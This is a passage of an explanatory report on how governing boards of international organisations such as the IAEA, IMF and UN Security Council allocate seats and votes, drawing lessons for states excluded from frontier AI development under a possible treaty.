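# Board seats for excluded states: constituency-based governing boards and the oversight of frontier AI

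## What a board seat lets a state do

Many international organisations make decisions through two bodies. The plenary is a meeting of all member states, usually held once a year. A much smaller governing board, sometimes called a council, makes the main decisions between those meetings. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna-based body that inspects nuclear sites, has a plenary called the General Conference and a Board of Governors with 35 member states.

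Board seats matter most when the organisation oversees a technology that only some of its members may have. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states. Every other party promises not to acquire such weapons and accepts IAEA inspections. States restricted by such a bargain want some check on the others, and seats on the overseeing board are one check they can get.

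A similar bargain could arise over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. No treaty yet reserves it to a few states, but in September 2026 developing countries were already asking for a larger part in writing the rules, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). At the UN General Assembly that month, Pakistan backed calls to slow frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026).

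A privileged member is a state with a standing advantage on the board because it holds the restricted technology, provides most of the funding or is a great power. An excluded state belongs to the organisation but lacks that advantage. For AI, this would be a state that is not allowed to develop frontier AI.

### Ways onto a board

States get onto a board in three ways. A designated seat goes to a state that meets a set criterion. Under the IAEA Statute, for example, the outgoing Board designates the members most advanced in atomic technology. The plenary fills elected seats by vote, usually with regional quotas, as the General Conference does for the rest of the IAEA Board. A constituency is a group of states, sometimes with non-state members, that shares one seat. The Council of the Global Environment Facility, a fund for environmental projects, has 32 such seats, with 14 for developed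 countries, 16 for developing countries and two for economies in transition, typically from central planning to markets. The countries in each constituency agree on who serves as member and alternate, and for how long.

Each route to a seat has a different weakness for an excluded state. It cannot qualify for a designated seat that requires the technology it has given up. An elected seat on the IAEA Board lasts two years, and the holder cannot win the same kind of seat for the following term. A constituency keeps its seat permanently, but most of its members are usually represented by another member's delegate.

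A state without a board seat can still vote in the plenary. At the IAEA, the plenary is the General Conference, which can send the budget back to the Board and make recommendations on any matter within the Statute, but cannot take over the Board's work.

A seat also does not always bring a vote. In June 2026, the IAEA Board voted on a demand that Iran declare its enriched uranium. Venezuela was one of the Board's 35 members but could not take part, diplomats said in Reuters' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks, diplomats say* (2026). Whatever the reason in that case, the IAEA Statute contains one general ground for losing a vote, which is arrears equal to two years of contributions, unless the General Conference excuses them.

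### Veto, delay and comment

In September 2026 the IAEA Board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council for breaching its non-proliferation obligations, with 23 in favour, three against (Russia, China and Niger) and eight abstentions (Murphy 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Russia and China could not block the resolution because each has only one vote on the Board. As permanent members of the Security Council, both have a veto there, so Murphy judged it unlikely to take concrete action against Iran.

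A veto is the power to defeat a decision permanently. One member may hold it alone, as in the Security Council, or a group may hold it together. A blocking minority is the smallest group that can defeat a proposal by not voting yes.

The power to delay a decision without defeating it comes partly from procedure. Under the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, the Board cannot vote on a proposal that costs money until the Director General has reported on its financial implications. A motion to adjourn the debate needs a majority, so a minority cannot use it alone. But the quorum is two-thirds of the Board's 35 members, or 24, so any 12 could prevent a meeting from deciding anything by staying away.

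Blocking a proposal may only delay it. The IAEA Board may not reconsider a rejected proposal for four months unless two-thirds of those voting agree, but after that the sponsors can try again. A blocking minority on this Board therefore defeats a proposal permanently only if it holds together each time the proposal returns.

A comment-only role gives a state the right to be informed or heard, but no vote that counts. The IAEA Board, for example, can invite states without a seat to attend its meetings. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft AI treaty that would give most of the world this kind of role at best. The treaty's Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China. They could invite other parties to join a debate and show them sensitive information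 for that purpose, but only Council members would decide. The treaty would ban the largest AI training runs for everyone, including the two powers, so their privilege would be control over the rules.

### Counting a blocking minority

What excluded states can do with board seats depends on how many they hold, but also on the majority required, whether abstentions count, what happens if the board fails to decide, who sets the agenda, and what information members receive.

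The majority is the easiest to work out. Suppose a board has n members and a proposal needs q yes votes. If b members refuse to vote yes, at most n − b yes votes remain, and the proposal fails once n − b is smaller than q. The smallest b for which that holds is

n − q + 1.

On a board of 35 where everyone votes, a simple majority is 18, so 35 − 18 + 1 = 18 members can block a decision. A two-thirds majority is 24, so 12 can block. Unanimity requires all 35 votes, so one member can block.

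A high majority requirement helps excluded states only when they want to prevent something. With 12 votes out of 35, they can block a proposal that needs two-thirds, but they need 12 more votes to pass one of their own. In 1971, the sociologist James Coleman distinguished between the power to prevent action and the power to initiate it. *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices* (Leech 2002) explains how to measure both, using every possible pattern of yes and no votes. A member's power to prevent action is the share of passing patterns in which the proposal would fail if that member switched to no. Its power to initiate action is the share of failing patterns in which the proposal would pass if that member switched to yes.

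On a board of 35 equal votes, a member's power to prevent and power to initiate are both about 14 per cent under a simple majority. Under a two-thirds majority, the power to prevent rises to about 41 per cent and the power to initiate falls below 1 per cent. The board also becomes far less able to act, because only about 2 per cent of voting patterns pass a proposal, compared with half under a simple majority. These figures treat every pattern as equally likely, which is never true of real boards, because their members form alliances. Leech defends the assumption as a description of members' rights under a rule, but it would be a poor forecast of votes.

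### When members abstain

The blocking formula assumes that q is a fixed number of yes votes, in which case abstaining has the same effect as voting no. Many boards count differently. The IAEA Board, for example, requires a majority of members "present and voting", and a governor who abstains counts as not voting. The formula still works there if n is replaced by the number of votes cast, but only no votes can block, and a tie defeats the proposal.

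| Votes cast on a board of 35 | No votes that defeat a simple majority | No votes that defeat a two-thirds majority |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 18 | 12 |
| 30 | 15 | 11 |
| 24 | 12 | 9 |

Abstentions can hurt a proposal's opponents when the abstainers come from their own ranks. Suppose 17 members favour a proposal and 18 dislike it. If all 18 vote no, it fails. If two of them abstain to avoid offending a powerful sponsor, it passes by 17 to 16.

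Something close to this happened in 2011, when the IAEA Board reported Syria to the Security Council over an alleged secret reactor. Naharnet's *IAEA Reports Syria to Security Council over Secret Reactor Claims* gives the count as 17 in favour, six against, 11 abstentions and one absence. Fewer than half the members supported the resolution, as Arms Control Wonk (2011) pointed out, but it passed comfortably because it needed only 12 of the 23 votes cast. Had all 11 abstainers voted no, the resolution would have failed in a 17–17 tie. In the Iran vote of September 2026, by contrast, the eight abstainers did not have enough votes to block, since joining the three noes would have made only 11 against 23.

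Felsenthal and Machover found in *Misreporting rules* that both specialist literature and introductory textbooks widely and wrongly describe abstentions in the Security Council and the US Congress as no votes. Machover's *Response to Braham and Steffen* also distinguishes a member who says "I abstain" from one who stays away. In legislatures, only the first normally counts towards the quorum, so a state that wants to delay a decision by preventing a quorum has to stay away.

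The GEF Council decides by consensus, which it defines as no member objecting. One objection is therefore enough to block a proposal. But silence counts as assent, so a member that wants to block a proposal has to object openly, even if no other member does.

### Permission to act and orders to stop

A default rule determines whether an activity goes ahead if the board fails to decide. It can matter more than the majority required for a decision, because a veto can only keep the default in place.

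Suppose 12 excluded states on a board of 35 want to prevent a hazardous activity, and decisions need a two-thirds majority. If the activity is forbidden until the board permits it, the board votes on a permit, and the 12 can defeat it. If the activity is lawful until the board stops it, the board votes on a stop order under the same two-thirds rule. The same 12 states then need 24 votes to stop the activity, and any 12 members that support it can keep it running.

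Leech takes an example from Coleman in which any farmer along a stream can pollute it alone, while collective action to prevent the pollution would probably need a majority. Leech also gives the example of a fire alarm, which any one person can raise and the others have very little power to prevent. Unlike polluting the stream, raising the alarm protects everybody. A board could similarly make protective action easy by setting a low threshold for stop orders. If 12 votes out of 35 were enough to suspend an activity, then by the blocking formula it would take 24 members to prevent a suspension.

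World trade law shows the effect of reversing a default without changing the membership. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a panel's ruling took effect only if all members agreed to adopt it, so the losing state could block it. *Introduction: Anatomy of the WTO Impasse* explains that the founders of the World Trade Organization reversed this rule. A ruling now stands unless every member agrees to reject it, so a single state, normally the winner, can prevent its rejection.

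Anyone drafting limits on frontier AI must also choose which states can block a decision. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares ways to end a cap on the computing power used to train an AI system. The cap could run for a fixed term, at the end of which a conference would vote on an extension. States that want development to resume would then only have to block the extension, and Finke expects that developers who saw this coming could use the remaining time to prepare. If the treaty instead had no provision for ending it, termination would as a rule need the consent of all parties, so any state that wanted the cap to stay could block termination.

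Scher and colleagues use both defaults in their draft treaty. If the Executive Council cannot reach consensus on changing a limit, the existing limit remains. The head of the treaty's technical body can change a limit in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Either power could therefore block a permanent loosening of the rules or let an emergency tightening expire.

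### Drafts and documents

Members can vote only on what somebody puts in front of them. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal 1978) studies officials who propose a budget that voters can accept or reject but cannot amend. An official who wants the largest possible budget can get more when rejection would leave voters worse off. Suppose the deciding voter's ideal budget is 100, and this voter minds overspending and underspending equally. If rejection would leave a budget of 80, the voter will accept anything up to 120. If it would leave no budget, the voter will accept up to 200.

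On an oversight board, the states that write the drafts could have a similar advantage. If failing to agree would leave a technology without limits, excluded states that fear it may accept very weak ones. But this result depends on the drafters having a monopoly on proposals, which the IAEA's rules weaken. Governors can propose amendments, which the Board votes on before the main text. Any IAEA member state, even one without a Board seat, can have an item put on the provisional agenda, although a majority of the Board can delete or defer it at the meeting. In the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, technical changes start with the head of the technical body, whom the Executive Council appoints and can recall.

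A state needs information to vote with confidence. IAEA governors normally receive the agenda and supporting documents at least 72 hours before a meeting, and particularly important documents, such as draft budgets, at least 45 days before. Three days is not long for a ministry without nuclear specialists to examine a technical file. States off the Board have less information, because the Board meets in private unless it decides otherwise, and they receive the summary records only after the meeting. The Statute also forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets, subject to their duties to the Agency.

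The strength of the evidence was one factor in the IAEA board's 2011 vote on referring Syria to the UN. The agency had assessed that a building bombed by Israel was "very likely" a reactor. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN* reports that diplomats from several of the abstaining countries told the magazine their governments did not find the case strong enough for a referral, and noted that the assessment was not definitive.

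## Grouped seats at the IMF and elected seats at the Security Council, from the 1940s

The blocking formula treats each board seat as one independent voter. But a seat may represent twenty states that disagree, and its holder may depend on a much richer member for aid. Both complications date from the 1940s. The founders of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial difficulty, made most states pool their votes to elect a shared director. The founders of the United Nations gave the Security Council both elected members and five permanent members with vetoes.

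### Constituencies and block votes

A conference at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, planned the IMF and the World Bank in 1944, with nearly identical structures. Each has a governing board called the Executive Board, whose members are executive directors. The "Board of Governors" at both institutions is the plenary, although the IAEA uses that name for its governing board. Votes at the IMF and the World Bank depend largely on money. The GEF, which began inside the World Bank, later replaced this arrangement with its own.

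Each IMF member has the same number of basic votes, plus votes in proportion to its quota, which is its financial contribution to the Fund. Basic votes give small states a minimum of influence. They made up 11.3 per cent of the total in 1946, according to Leech and Leech's *Voting Power in the Bretton Woods Institutions*. By 2003, when each member had 250 basic votes, their share had fallen to about 2.1 per cent. A reform in 2011 raised it to about 5.5 per cent.

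The IMF's original Articles of Agreement gave the five largest members a director each, set aside two seats for Latin American republics and left five for everyone else. Most states therefore had to combine behind a candidate, and these groups became the constituencies. The Articles do not specify how a constituency should work. Elections take place every two years, and a constituency is formally just the countries whose votes elected the same director at the last one. By 2003 the Fund had 184 members and 24 directors. Eight directors represented a single country each, and the other 16 represented an average of eleven.

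A director must cast all of a constituency's votes on the same side. The Articles as amended under a Board reform agreed in 2010, reprinted in the Indonesian presidential regulation *Peraturan Presiden No 89 Tahun 2012* (2012), still require a director's votes to be "cast as a unit". When the members of a constituency disagree, the director decides what to do, and can put their differing views on record or abstain. A country's votes can therefore count towards a decision that it opposes.

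### Voting power inside a constituency

Leech and Leech measured what this does to smaller members with the Penrose power index. A member's index is the share of all possible patterns of yes and no votes by the other members in which its own vote would decide the result. The index equals the harmonic mean, a type of average, of Coleman's measures of a member's power to prevent action and its power to initiate action.

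A country can have votes and still have an index of zero, as Luxembourg did in the European Economic Community from 1958 to 1972. France, Italy and West Germany each had four votes, Belgium and the Netherlands each had two, and Luxembourg had one. Decisions by qualified majority needed 12 votes. Luxembourg could change the result only if the other yes votes came to exactly 11, which was impossible because all the other members had even numbers of votes. Belgium could decide the result in 6 of the 32 possible combinations of votes by the other five members, for an index of about 0.19. West Germany could do so in 10, for an index of about 0.31.

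The same thing happened inside an IMF constituency that Spain, Mexico and Venezuela shared with five Central American countries. The table gives each member's votes in 2003 and what its power index would have been if the constituency had decided by simple majority.

| Member | Votes | Share of the constituency's votes | Power index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 30,739 | 33.1% | 0.5 |
| Venezuela | 26,841 | 28.9% | 0.5 |
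| Mexico | 26,108 | 28.1% | 0.5 |
| Costa Rica, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras and Nicaragua together | 9,301 | 10.0% | 0 for each |

A majority was 46,495 votes. Any two of the three large members together had more than that, but none of the three could reach it with only the small members. Even Spain and all five Central American countries would have had 40,040 votes. So the five could never change the result, although they supplied a tenth of the votes that the director cast.

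To compare countries across the whole Fund, Leech and Leech multiplied each country's index inside its constituency by the constituency's index on the Executive Board. For Mexico, this gives 0.5 × 0.122, or about 0.061, compared with 0.043 in the Board of Governors, where every country votes separately. Mexico therefore gained power from sharing a seat, while its Central American partners lost all of theirs.

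Small differences in votes can determine whether a member has any influence. In the IMF's Nordic-Baltic constituency, Sweden, Finland and Estonia together would have been 144 votes short of a majority, but Sweden, Finland and Iceland would have had one. Estonia's 902 votes could not decide any result there. At the World Bank, where the weights were slightly different, Estonia could decide the result in 2 of the 128 ways the other seven members could vote.

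Most of the powerless countries lacked power simply because one member of their constituency had more than half the votes. Italy, Canada, Switzerland, Brazil and India each had such a majority. In total, 41 of the IMF's 184 members had no power within their constituencies. A dominant member, however, gained a good deal. Belgium had 2.13 per cent of all IMF votes, but the director of its constituency cast 5.14 per cent, more than the French or British director.

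In 2003 the United States had 17.1 per cent of the votes at the IMF, which gave it 21.5 per cent of the voting power on the Executive Board under a simple majority. Some major decisions need 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States can veto them alone. Its later share of 16.52 per cent, reported by the Bretton Woods Project (2020), a group that monitors the IMF and the World Bank, is still enough for a veto.

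All the figures for power inside constituencies assume that members decide by majority vote, which they seldom do. The Articles require such a vote within a constituency only to replace a director who leaves early, and Leech and Leech call their model "very stylized". A small country can also join another constituency at the next election. The Executive Board normally decides by consensus, although this may involve an informal tally of the weighted votes of the directors who speak on each side.

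However, informality may not help the smaller members. Leech and Leech cite several commentators who found that directors tend to put their own country first and to regard approaches from other members as interference. A director may therefore represent only one of the countries that share the seat. Allowing directors to split their votes would remove part of the problem, since the distortion that Leech and Leech describe arises only when a director must cast all the votes as a block.

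### A third chair for sub-Saharan Africa

No member dominated the two sub-Saharan African constituencies, and the director's post rotated, but both were very large. In 2003 one had 20 members and 3.18 per cent of the Fund's votes, and the other had 24 members and only 1.41 per cent.

In November 2024 the IMF added a third director for sub-Saharan Africa, bringing its Executive Board to 25 directors. MyJoyOnline reported that Wautabouna Ouattara of Ivory Coast took the new seat, the first added since 1992. The region's 45 members now form three constituencies instead of two, according to Business Today's *IMF Expands Executive Board To 25* (2024). The IMF (2024) said it added the seat because groups of 22 or 23 countries struggled to voice all their members' concerns.

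If the 45 countries were divided equally and took two-year turns, the cycle would shorten from about 45 years to about 30. But the change added no votes, because votes depend on membership and quotas. Three directors now share roughly the votes that two cast before. The region gained another speaker and another office, which may help in a body that prefers consensus, but it is no closer to a blocking minority.

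The Board still had 25 directors in November 2026, according to the IMF's list. The Diriyah Guiding Principles, which the IMF (2026) published in April, make the 2025 Board the baseline for any further change in its size or composition. They also call for protecting the representation of the poorest members. Rotation continues, and allAfrica's *Angola* (2026) reported that Angola was due to take over one African chair from Mozambique in November 2026 for two years. Complaints have continued despite the third African chair. In allAfrica's *Sénégal* (2026), Désiré Assogbavi, an adviser at the Open Society Foundations, calls Africa's weak representation on the Board a major obstacle for the continent.

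### The collective veto of elected members

The League of Nations had elected seats on its council from 1920, but its decisions generally required unanimity, so any member could block one. The Security Council's ten elected members, who serve two-year terms, have no individual veto.

A resolution needs nine yes votes out of 15. By the blocking formula, 15 − 9 + 1 = 7 members can defeat a draft, so seven elected members acting together have a collective veto, even if all five permanent members support the draft. Before an amendment to the UN Charter enlarged the Council in 1965, it had 11 members and needed seven yes votes, so five of the six elected members had to act together to block a draft.

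A permanent member has to vote no to use its veto, but elected members can together block a draft by abstaining, because the Council needs a fixed number of yes votes to adopt it. Abstaining lets them avoid openly opposing the draft's sponsors. They still have to resist pressure from those sponsors, and a powerful state that is one or two votes short has good reason to try to win them over.

### Aid for votes

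In 1990 Yemen voted against the resolution that authorised force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. James Baker, the US Secretary of State, reportedly called this "the most expensive vote they ever cast", and the United States then cut $70 million in aid, according to Naked Capitalism's *Dirty Work* (2018).

*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) compares the aid a country received while on the Council with what it received at other times, using data on many countries over many years. US aid rose by 59 per cent when a country joined, and UN aid by 8 per cent. The increase was larger in years of major diplomatic events, when a vote should be worth more, and its timing closely followed the country's election and departure. The rise in UN aid seems to have come from UNICEF, the UN children's fund, over which the United States has considerable influence.

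The direction of the effect is more certain than its size in important years. A draft of the study (Kuziemko and Werker, 2004) estimates that US economic aid rises by 77 per cent in a typical important year. *Foreign Aid Used to Manipulate U.N. Votes*, a Mother Jones article on the published version, reports a rise of 166 per cent for periods when the Council was very active. The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing.

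Higher aid does not prove that anyone bought a vote. Game Theory 101's *Bribery on the Security Council* lists other explanations. For example, a seat might make a country's needs more visible to Washington, or a country that becomes more active in world affairs might attract both aid and election to the Council. Aid fell back when the term ended, which counts against a lasting rise in the country's importance. Kuziemko and Werker also took this fall as evidence against the visibility explanation, but it is weaker evidence there, because American officials could give a country more attention for exactly as long as it has a seat, and the most attention during a crisis, without asking for anything in return.

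*Buying Votes and International Organizations* provides a better test by comparing how Security Council members voted from 1960 to 2015 with the US aid and IMF loans they received. Its hypothesis is that the United States gives aid directly to countries that the American public likes, and uses international organisations to reward those that the public distrusts. Consistent with this, allies that voted with the United States received more direct aid, while less friendly countries that did so received more IMF loans.

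Attention alone would not explain why rewards depended on the vote. But a government moving closer to Washington for other reasons might both vote with it and receive more help, so we can't tell from the result how many votes the money changed. The result is still reason enough for anyone designing a board to expect that a privileged member will try to win over poorer elected members one at a time, possibly through another organisation in which it has a large share of the votes.

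### The Iraq draft of March 2003

Pressure does not always work. On 7 March 2003, the United States, Britain and Spain introduced a draft resolution in the Security Council that gave Iraq until 17 March to disarm or face war (Al-Bab, *Draft resolution on Iraq*, 2003). Reuters (2003) reported that three days later, after intense negotiations, US diplomats were sure of only four votes, those of the United States, Britain, Spain and Bulgaria.

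France, Russia and China had rejected the draft, and Germany and Syria also opposed it. The US government account *U.S., U.K., Spain Will Not Call for U.N. Security Council Vote* lists the six remaining elected members as Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan. All six said they were undecided. The sponsors needed five of them to reach nine votes, so any two could have defeated the draft by abstaining.

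The sponsors gave up on 17 March without calling a vote. The episode is an imperfect test of the collective veto because France had also threatened to use its individual one. John Negroponte, the US ambassador, said that the vote would have been close but that the veto threat had made counting votes "a secondary consideration". The Council on Foreign Relations' *IRAQ* says that the draft never attracted more than four votes. Some of the undecided members might have changed their minds, but the sponsors had not won them over in ten days.

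Withholding those votes did not prevent the war. The United States had said repeatedly that it would fight with or without a new resolution, and many observers thought it was seeking one mainly to help the British prime minister, Tony Blair, who needed UN backing at home. MEED's *Debate on second Iraq resolution continues at UN* (2003) describes this view. When the sponsors withdrew the draft, days before the invasion, the British ambassador, Jeremy Greenstock, said they would "reserve their right to take their own steps" (UN News, 2003).

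The default rule formally favoured the war's opponents. The UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Council's authorisation, so the prohibition should have stayed in place if a draft resolution failed. The United States and Britain argued that earlier resolutions already authorised them to act, and they had the armies to do so.

Once the fighting started, a blocking minority no longer helped the opponents, who needed the Council to pass a resolution. Arab states considered a draft demanding an immediate halt, but their diplomats doubted they could find nine votes, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. Even with nine, they would have faced American and British vetoes. They also feared that a defeat would make the invasion look legitimate.

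The undecided members could deny the sponsors the Council's approval, which mattered politically, especially in Britain, but the sponsors had the means to invade without it. A board's veto has the same limit wherever a state can carry out the forbidden activity with its own resources. A state with its own chips, data centres and engineers could go ahead with a frontier AI training run after a board had refused permission, unless other states could deter it.

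## The IAEA Board of Governors: how its seats were divided, 1955 to 2026

The IAEA's founders gave every governor one vote and no veto, and the privileged states get their advantage from the rules on who sits on the Board. States were arguing about those rules, now in Article VI of the Agency's Statute, before the Agency existed. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces the argument through the Agency's archives.

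### The bargain of 1956

In August 1955 the United States sent 84 governments a draft statute that proposed a Board of 16 members. Five seats would go to the most important contributors of technical assistance and nuclear material, and five to other leading producers and contributors of material. The General Conference would elect only the remaining six. Israel complained that no other major international organisation chose its governing body in such a "tortuous" way.

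Most governments accepted that the leading contributors needed guaranteed seats. The second group of five was more controversial. Burma feared a "monopoly" by a few countries, and Denmark feared a new division of nations into unequal groups. Egypt wanted states that claimed superiority in atomic energy to prove it. Belgium, then one of the main producers of source material (chiefly uranium), replied that there would be no Agency without the producers, so they were entitled to seats.

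Twelve states met in Washington in early 1956 to revise the draft. India's delegate warned that a few industrially advanced countries were likely to dominate the Board, which would create "a colonial situation" in the atomic age. India proposed dividing the world into eight areas, and the group adopted its list with small changes. The areas were North America, Latin America, Western Europe, Eastern Europe, Africa and the Middle East, South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, and the Far East. The group settled on a Board of 23, a compromise that its defenders later called a "delicate balance".

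They defended it later that year in New York, where 86 states met to adopt the Statute. The Philippines wanted to turn the three seats for producers and suppliers into elected seats, but did not press for a vote. Liberia proposed splitting Africa and the Middle East into two areas and lost the vote. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria then proposed an amendment to guarantee the combined area two of the ten elected seats. Mexico warned that Latin America would want a similar guarantee, and the amendment failed. South Africa later said the vote was tied.

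### The first Board

The Board that took office in October 1957 had 13 designated members and ten elected ones.

| How members got their seats | Seats | First holders |
|---|---|---|
| Designated as the most advanced in atomic technology | 5 | Canada, France, Soviet Union, United Kingdom, United States |
| Designated as the most advanced in an area without one of those five | 5 | Australia, Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa |
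| Designated as producers of source material or suppliers of technical assistance | 3 | Czechoslovakia, Portugal, Sweden |
| Elected by the General Conference | 10 | Argentina, Egypt, Guatemala, Indonesia, Italy, Korea, Pakistan, Peru, Romania, Turkey |

Eleven of the 12 states that met in Washington received designated seats. The twelfth, Belgium, was one of four producers eligible for the two producers' seats, which no state could hold two years in a row. India, which had warned of domination by the advanced states, received a designated seat as the most advanced state in South Asia.

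Seven of the elected seats belonged to particular areas, and the other three were "floating" seats open to any area. South Africa later told the Board that the Washington negotiators had reached an unwritten understanding that two of the floating seats would go to Latin America and one to Africa and the Middle East. Africa and the Middle East would then have had two elected seats, including Egypt's. The Conference elected Guatemala and Peru, but it gave the third floating seat to Turkey, which the Agency counts as part of Western Europe. Morocco lost, so the African and Middle Eastern states did not get the second seat they had expected.

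South Africa admitted that not every government had committed itself to the understanding, but said the election had still created "a psychological situation of mistrust". South Africa was itself part of the difficulty, because it was under apartheid and held the only designated seat for Africa and the Middle East.

### Ghana and Tunisia: seats without votes

In 1960 the General Conference asked the Board for an amendment to improve the representation of Africa and the Middle East. South Africa proposed two more elected seats. Argentina, worried that Latin America would lose out, proposed two more designated seats instead, one for each area. The Soviet Union wanted to divide the whole Board equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral countries, because it thought the Western powers and their allies had an automatic majority.

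The version that succeeded came from Iraq and Mexico, and it raised the number of elected seats from ten to twelve and guaranteed three to Latin America and three to Africa and the Middle East. Only Argentina opposed it on the Board, and the General Conference approved it in 1961. But at the same session the Conference again failed to elect an African state, which India's governor called "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly".

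Two-thirds of the member states still had to accept the amendment. As a stopgap, Britain proposed inviting two African states to join the Board's work until the next General Conference, with all the rights of members except a vote. A few governors called this "second-class membership", but none voted against it. Ghana and Tunisia expressed interest in February 1962. They took their places that September, after another General Conference had elected no African state.

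They could only comment, but the role was generous because it let them into the Board's private meetings. The arrangement did little harm to Africa's claim to real seats, because the amendment was already on its way. The amendment came into force in 1963, and that year's Conference elected Congo, Morocco and Iran to the area's three guaranteed seats.

Speaking rights could also be used to argue against adding voting seats. By the 1990s the Board let non-members take part in its meetings under Rule 50 of its procedures. The IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute* (1995) lists reasons for keeping the Board at its existing size, including that Rule 50 already allowed every member state to participate.

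### From 25 seats to 35

The table shows how the Board has grown, using the dates in the IAEA's *Statute*. Mayhew dates the January 1963 amendment to 20 February and the December 1989 amendment to 1990. The last column applies the blocking formula to a two-thirds vote in which every member takes part.

| In force from | Designated | Elected | Total | Members needed to block a two-thirds vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
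| 29 July 1957 | 13 | 10 | 23 | 8 |
| 31 January 1963 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 9 |
| 1 June 1973 | 12 | 22 | 34 | 12 |
| 28 December 1989 | 13 | 22 | 35 | 12 |
| Approved in 1999, not in force | 18 | 25 | 43 | 15 |

Designated members had a majority until 1973, and elected members have had one since. But designated members have always had enough seats to block a two-thirds vote if they voted together, with exactly the 12 they needed in 1973. Seat counts don't show how they actually vote, and the group has included the United States and the Soviet Union, as well as India and Brazil. Most Board decisions also need only a simple majority.

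The number of elected seats increased greatly after the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. At a UN conference that summer, the states that would come under inspection asked for a Board that better reflected geography and the views of developing countries. The IAEA General Conference then asked for a review of Article VI.

By February 1970 a committee of the Board had eight rival proposals. Pakistan argued that any permanent seats should go only to the nuclear-weapon states. Belgium wanted to base seats on installed nuclear power and fuel production. The United Arab Republic (now Egypt) preferred a Board of 31 members, with four seats reserved for nuclear-weapon states. The Soviet Union also favoured 31, and argued that developing countries would have more weight on a smaller Board.

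Twenty of the Board's 25 members spoke for a plan that began with Italy, but the Board could not reach consensus and sent five proposals to the General Conference without recommending any. The Conference approved the Italian plan by 54 votes to nine, with 13 abstentions. The plan abolished the seats for producers and suppliers, made Africa a separate area and joined the Middle East to South Asia.

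The plan raised the number of elected seats from 12 to 22 and the number of seats for the world's most advanced states from five to nine. In 1973 Italy and West Germany were among the designated members. The plan may have passed because it gave designated seats to more industrial countries while giving developing countries more elected ones. The sponsors' willingness to win a vote without consensus also helped.

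The next amendment was for a single state. The People's Republic of China joined the Agency in 1984, and the Board agreed without discussion to raise the number of "most advanced" members from nine to ten, which the General Conference approved the same year. China has had a designated seat since 1984, although the amendment did not take effect until 1989. By 1984, African, Middle Eastern and South Asian states had been asking for more elected seats for seven years without success.

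### Arguments over enlargement, 1977 to 1999

That campaign began in 1977, when Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan proposed three more elected seats for Africa and two for the Middle East and South Asia. Africa had 25 of the Agency's 109 members, or 23 per cent, but only 15 per cent of the Board's seats. Pakistan calculated that states in the two areas waited more than nine years on average for a turn on the Board, compared with less than six elsewhere.

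Britain doubted that a larger Board would be efficient. The United States wanted seats to be allocated by technological advancement and financial support for the Agency as well as by geography. Niger answered that it would be absurd for regions with some of the main uranium producers to go unheard. Bangladesh said the United States had found a new definition of fair geographical distribution, based on technical knowledge.

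In 1978 the sponsors reduced their request to one more seat for each area, but they still could not get consensus. Senegal pointed out that the Conference had adopted the previous enlargement by a vote, but the Conference never voted on the 1977 proposal. Year after year it asked the Board to keep consulting, and the Board's composition stayed the same in the meantime. Opponents did not need a blocking minority as long as the sponsors would not force a vote.

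Spain and Italy each proposed a larger reform in the 1980s, with a Board of 44. Belgium supported the Spanish version partly because it preserved the "blocking third", which Belgium thought any proposal needed to have a chance. On a Board of 44, 15 members could block a two-thirds vote. The Spanish plan gave North America and Western Europe 13 seats between them, so they would have needed only two allies, such as Japan and Australia, to block a vote. This may explain Belgium's remark, though Belgium did not give the arithmetic itself.

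The United States objected that a 44-member Board would find consensus harder to reach and cost more to run. The sponsors replied that a larger Board would be more open and would bring in more medium-sized states without nuclear weapons. A working group in 1988 examined six ways to divide the seats: by number of states, population, nuclear power, research capability, source material and financial contributions. It concluded that no single measure was enough. The only practical result was that the Board opened two of its committees, on technical assistance and the budget, to states without Board seats, which it could do without amending the Statute.

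The 1995 report shows little agreement on the Board's size. At a meeting of 48 states in May that year, 16 supported some form of enlargement but split among three plans, 16 opposed any change in size, and 16 expressed no view. Developing countries also disagreed with each other. The African Group wanted a Board equal to a third of the Agency's membership, while Argentina had written that the Board was already about as large as it could be and still work well, according to the IAEA's *Revision of Article VI as a Whole* (1994).

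In 1997, the Board's chairman proposed a compromise that would have created 17 designated and 24 elected seats, with every designated seat belonging to an area (IAEA, *Article VI of the Statute*, 1997). It also included guidelines for judging which states were most advanced and a list assigning every member to an area. These changes could take effect only as a package. The package stalled once the African Group submitted a different amendment. A Japanese proposal in 1998 became the basis for the final agreement, and the General Conference approved the resulting amendment on 1 October 1999.

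### The amendment of 1999

The amendment would add eight seats to the Board, making 43. Five of the new seats would be designated and three elected, so the elected share would fall from 63 per cent to 58 per cent. Developing countries could still gain, since some of the designated seats would go to their areas. Under the 1977 proposal, by contrast, every new seat would have been elected.

Two conditions have kept the amendment from taking effect. The first is that two-thirds of the Agency's members must accept it. The IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025) counted 68 acceptances in July 2025, when 120 were needed. The Dutch government's Treaty Database, on its page for the *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute*, adds Niger in December 2025 and Senegal in April 2026, bringing the total to 70.

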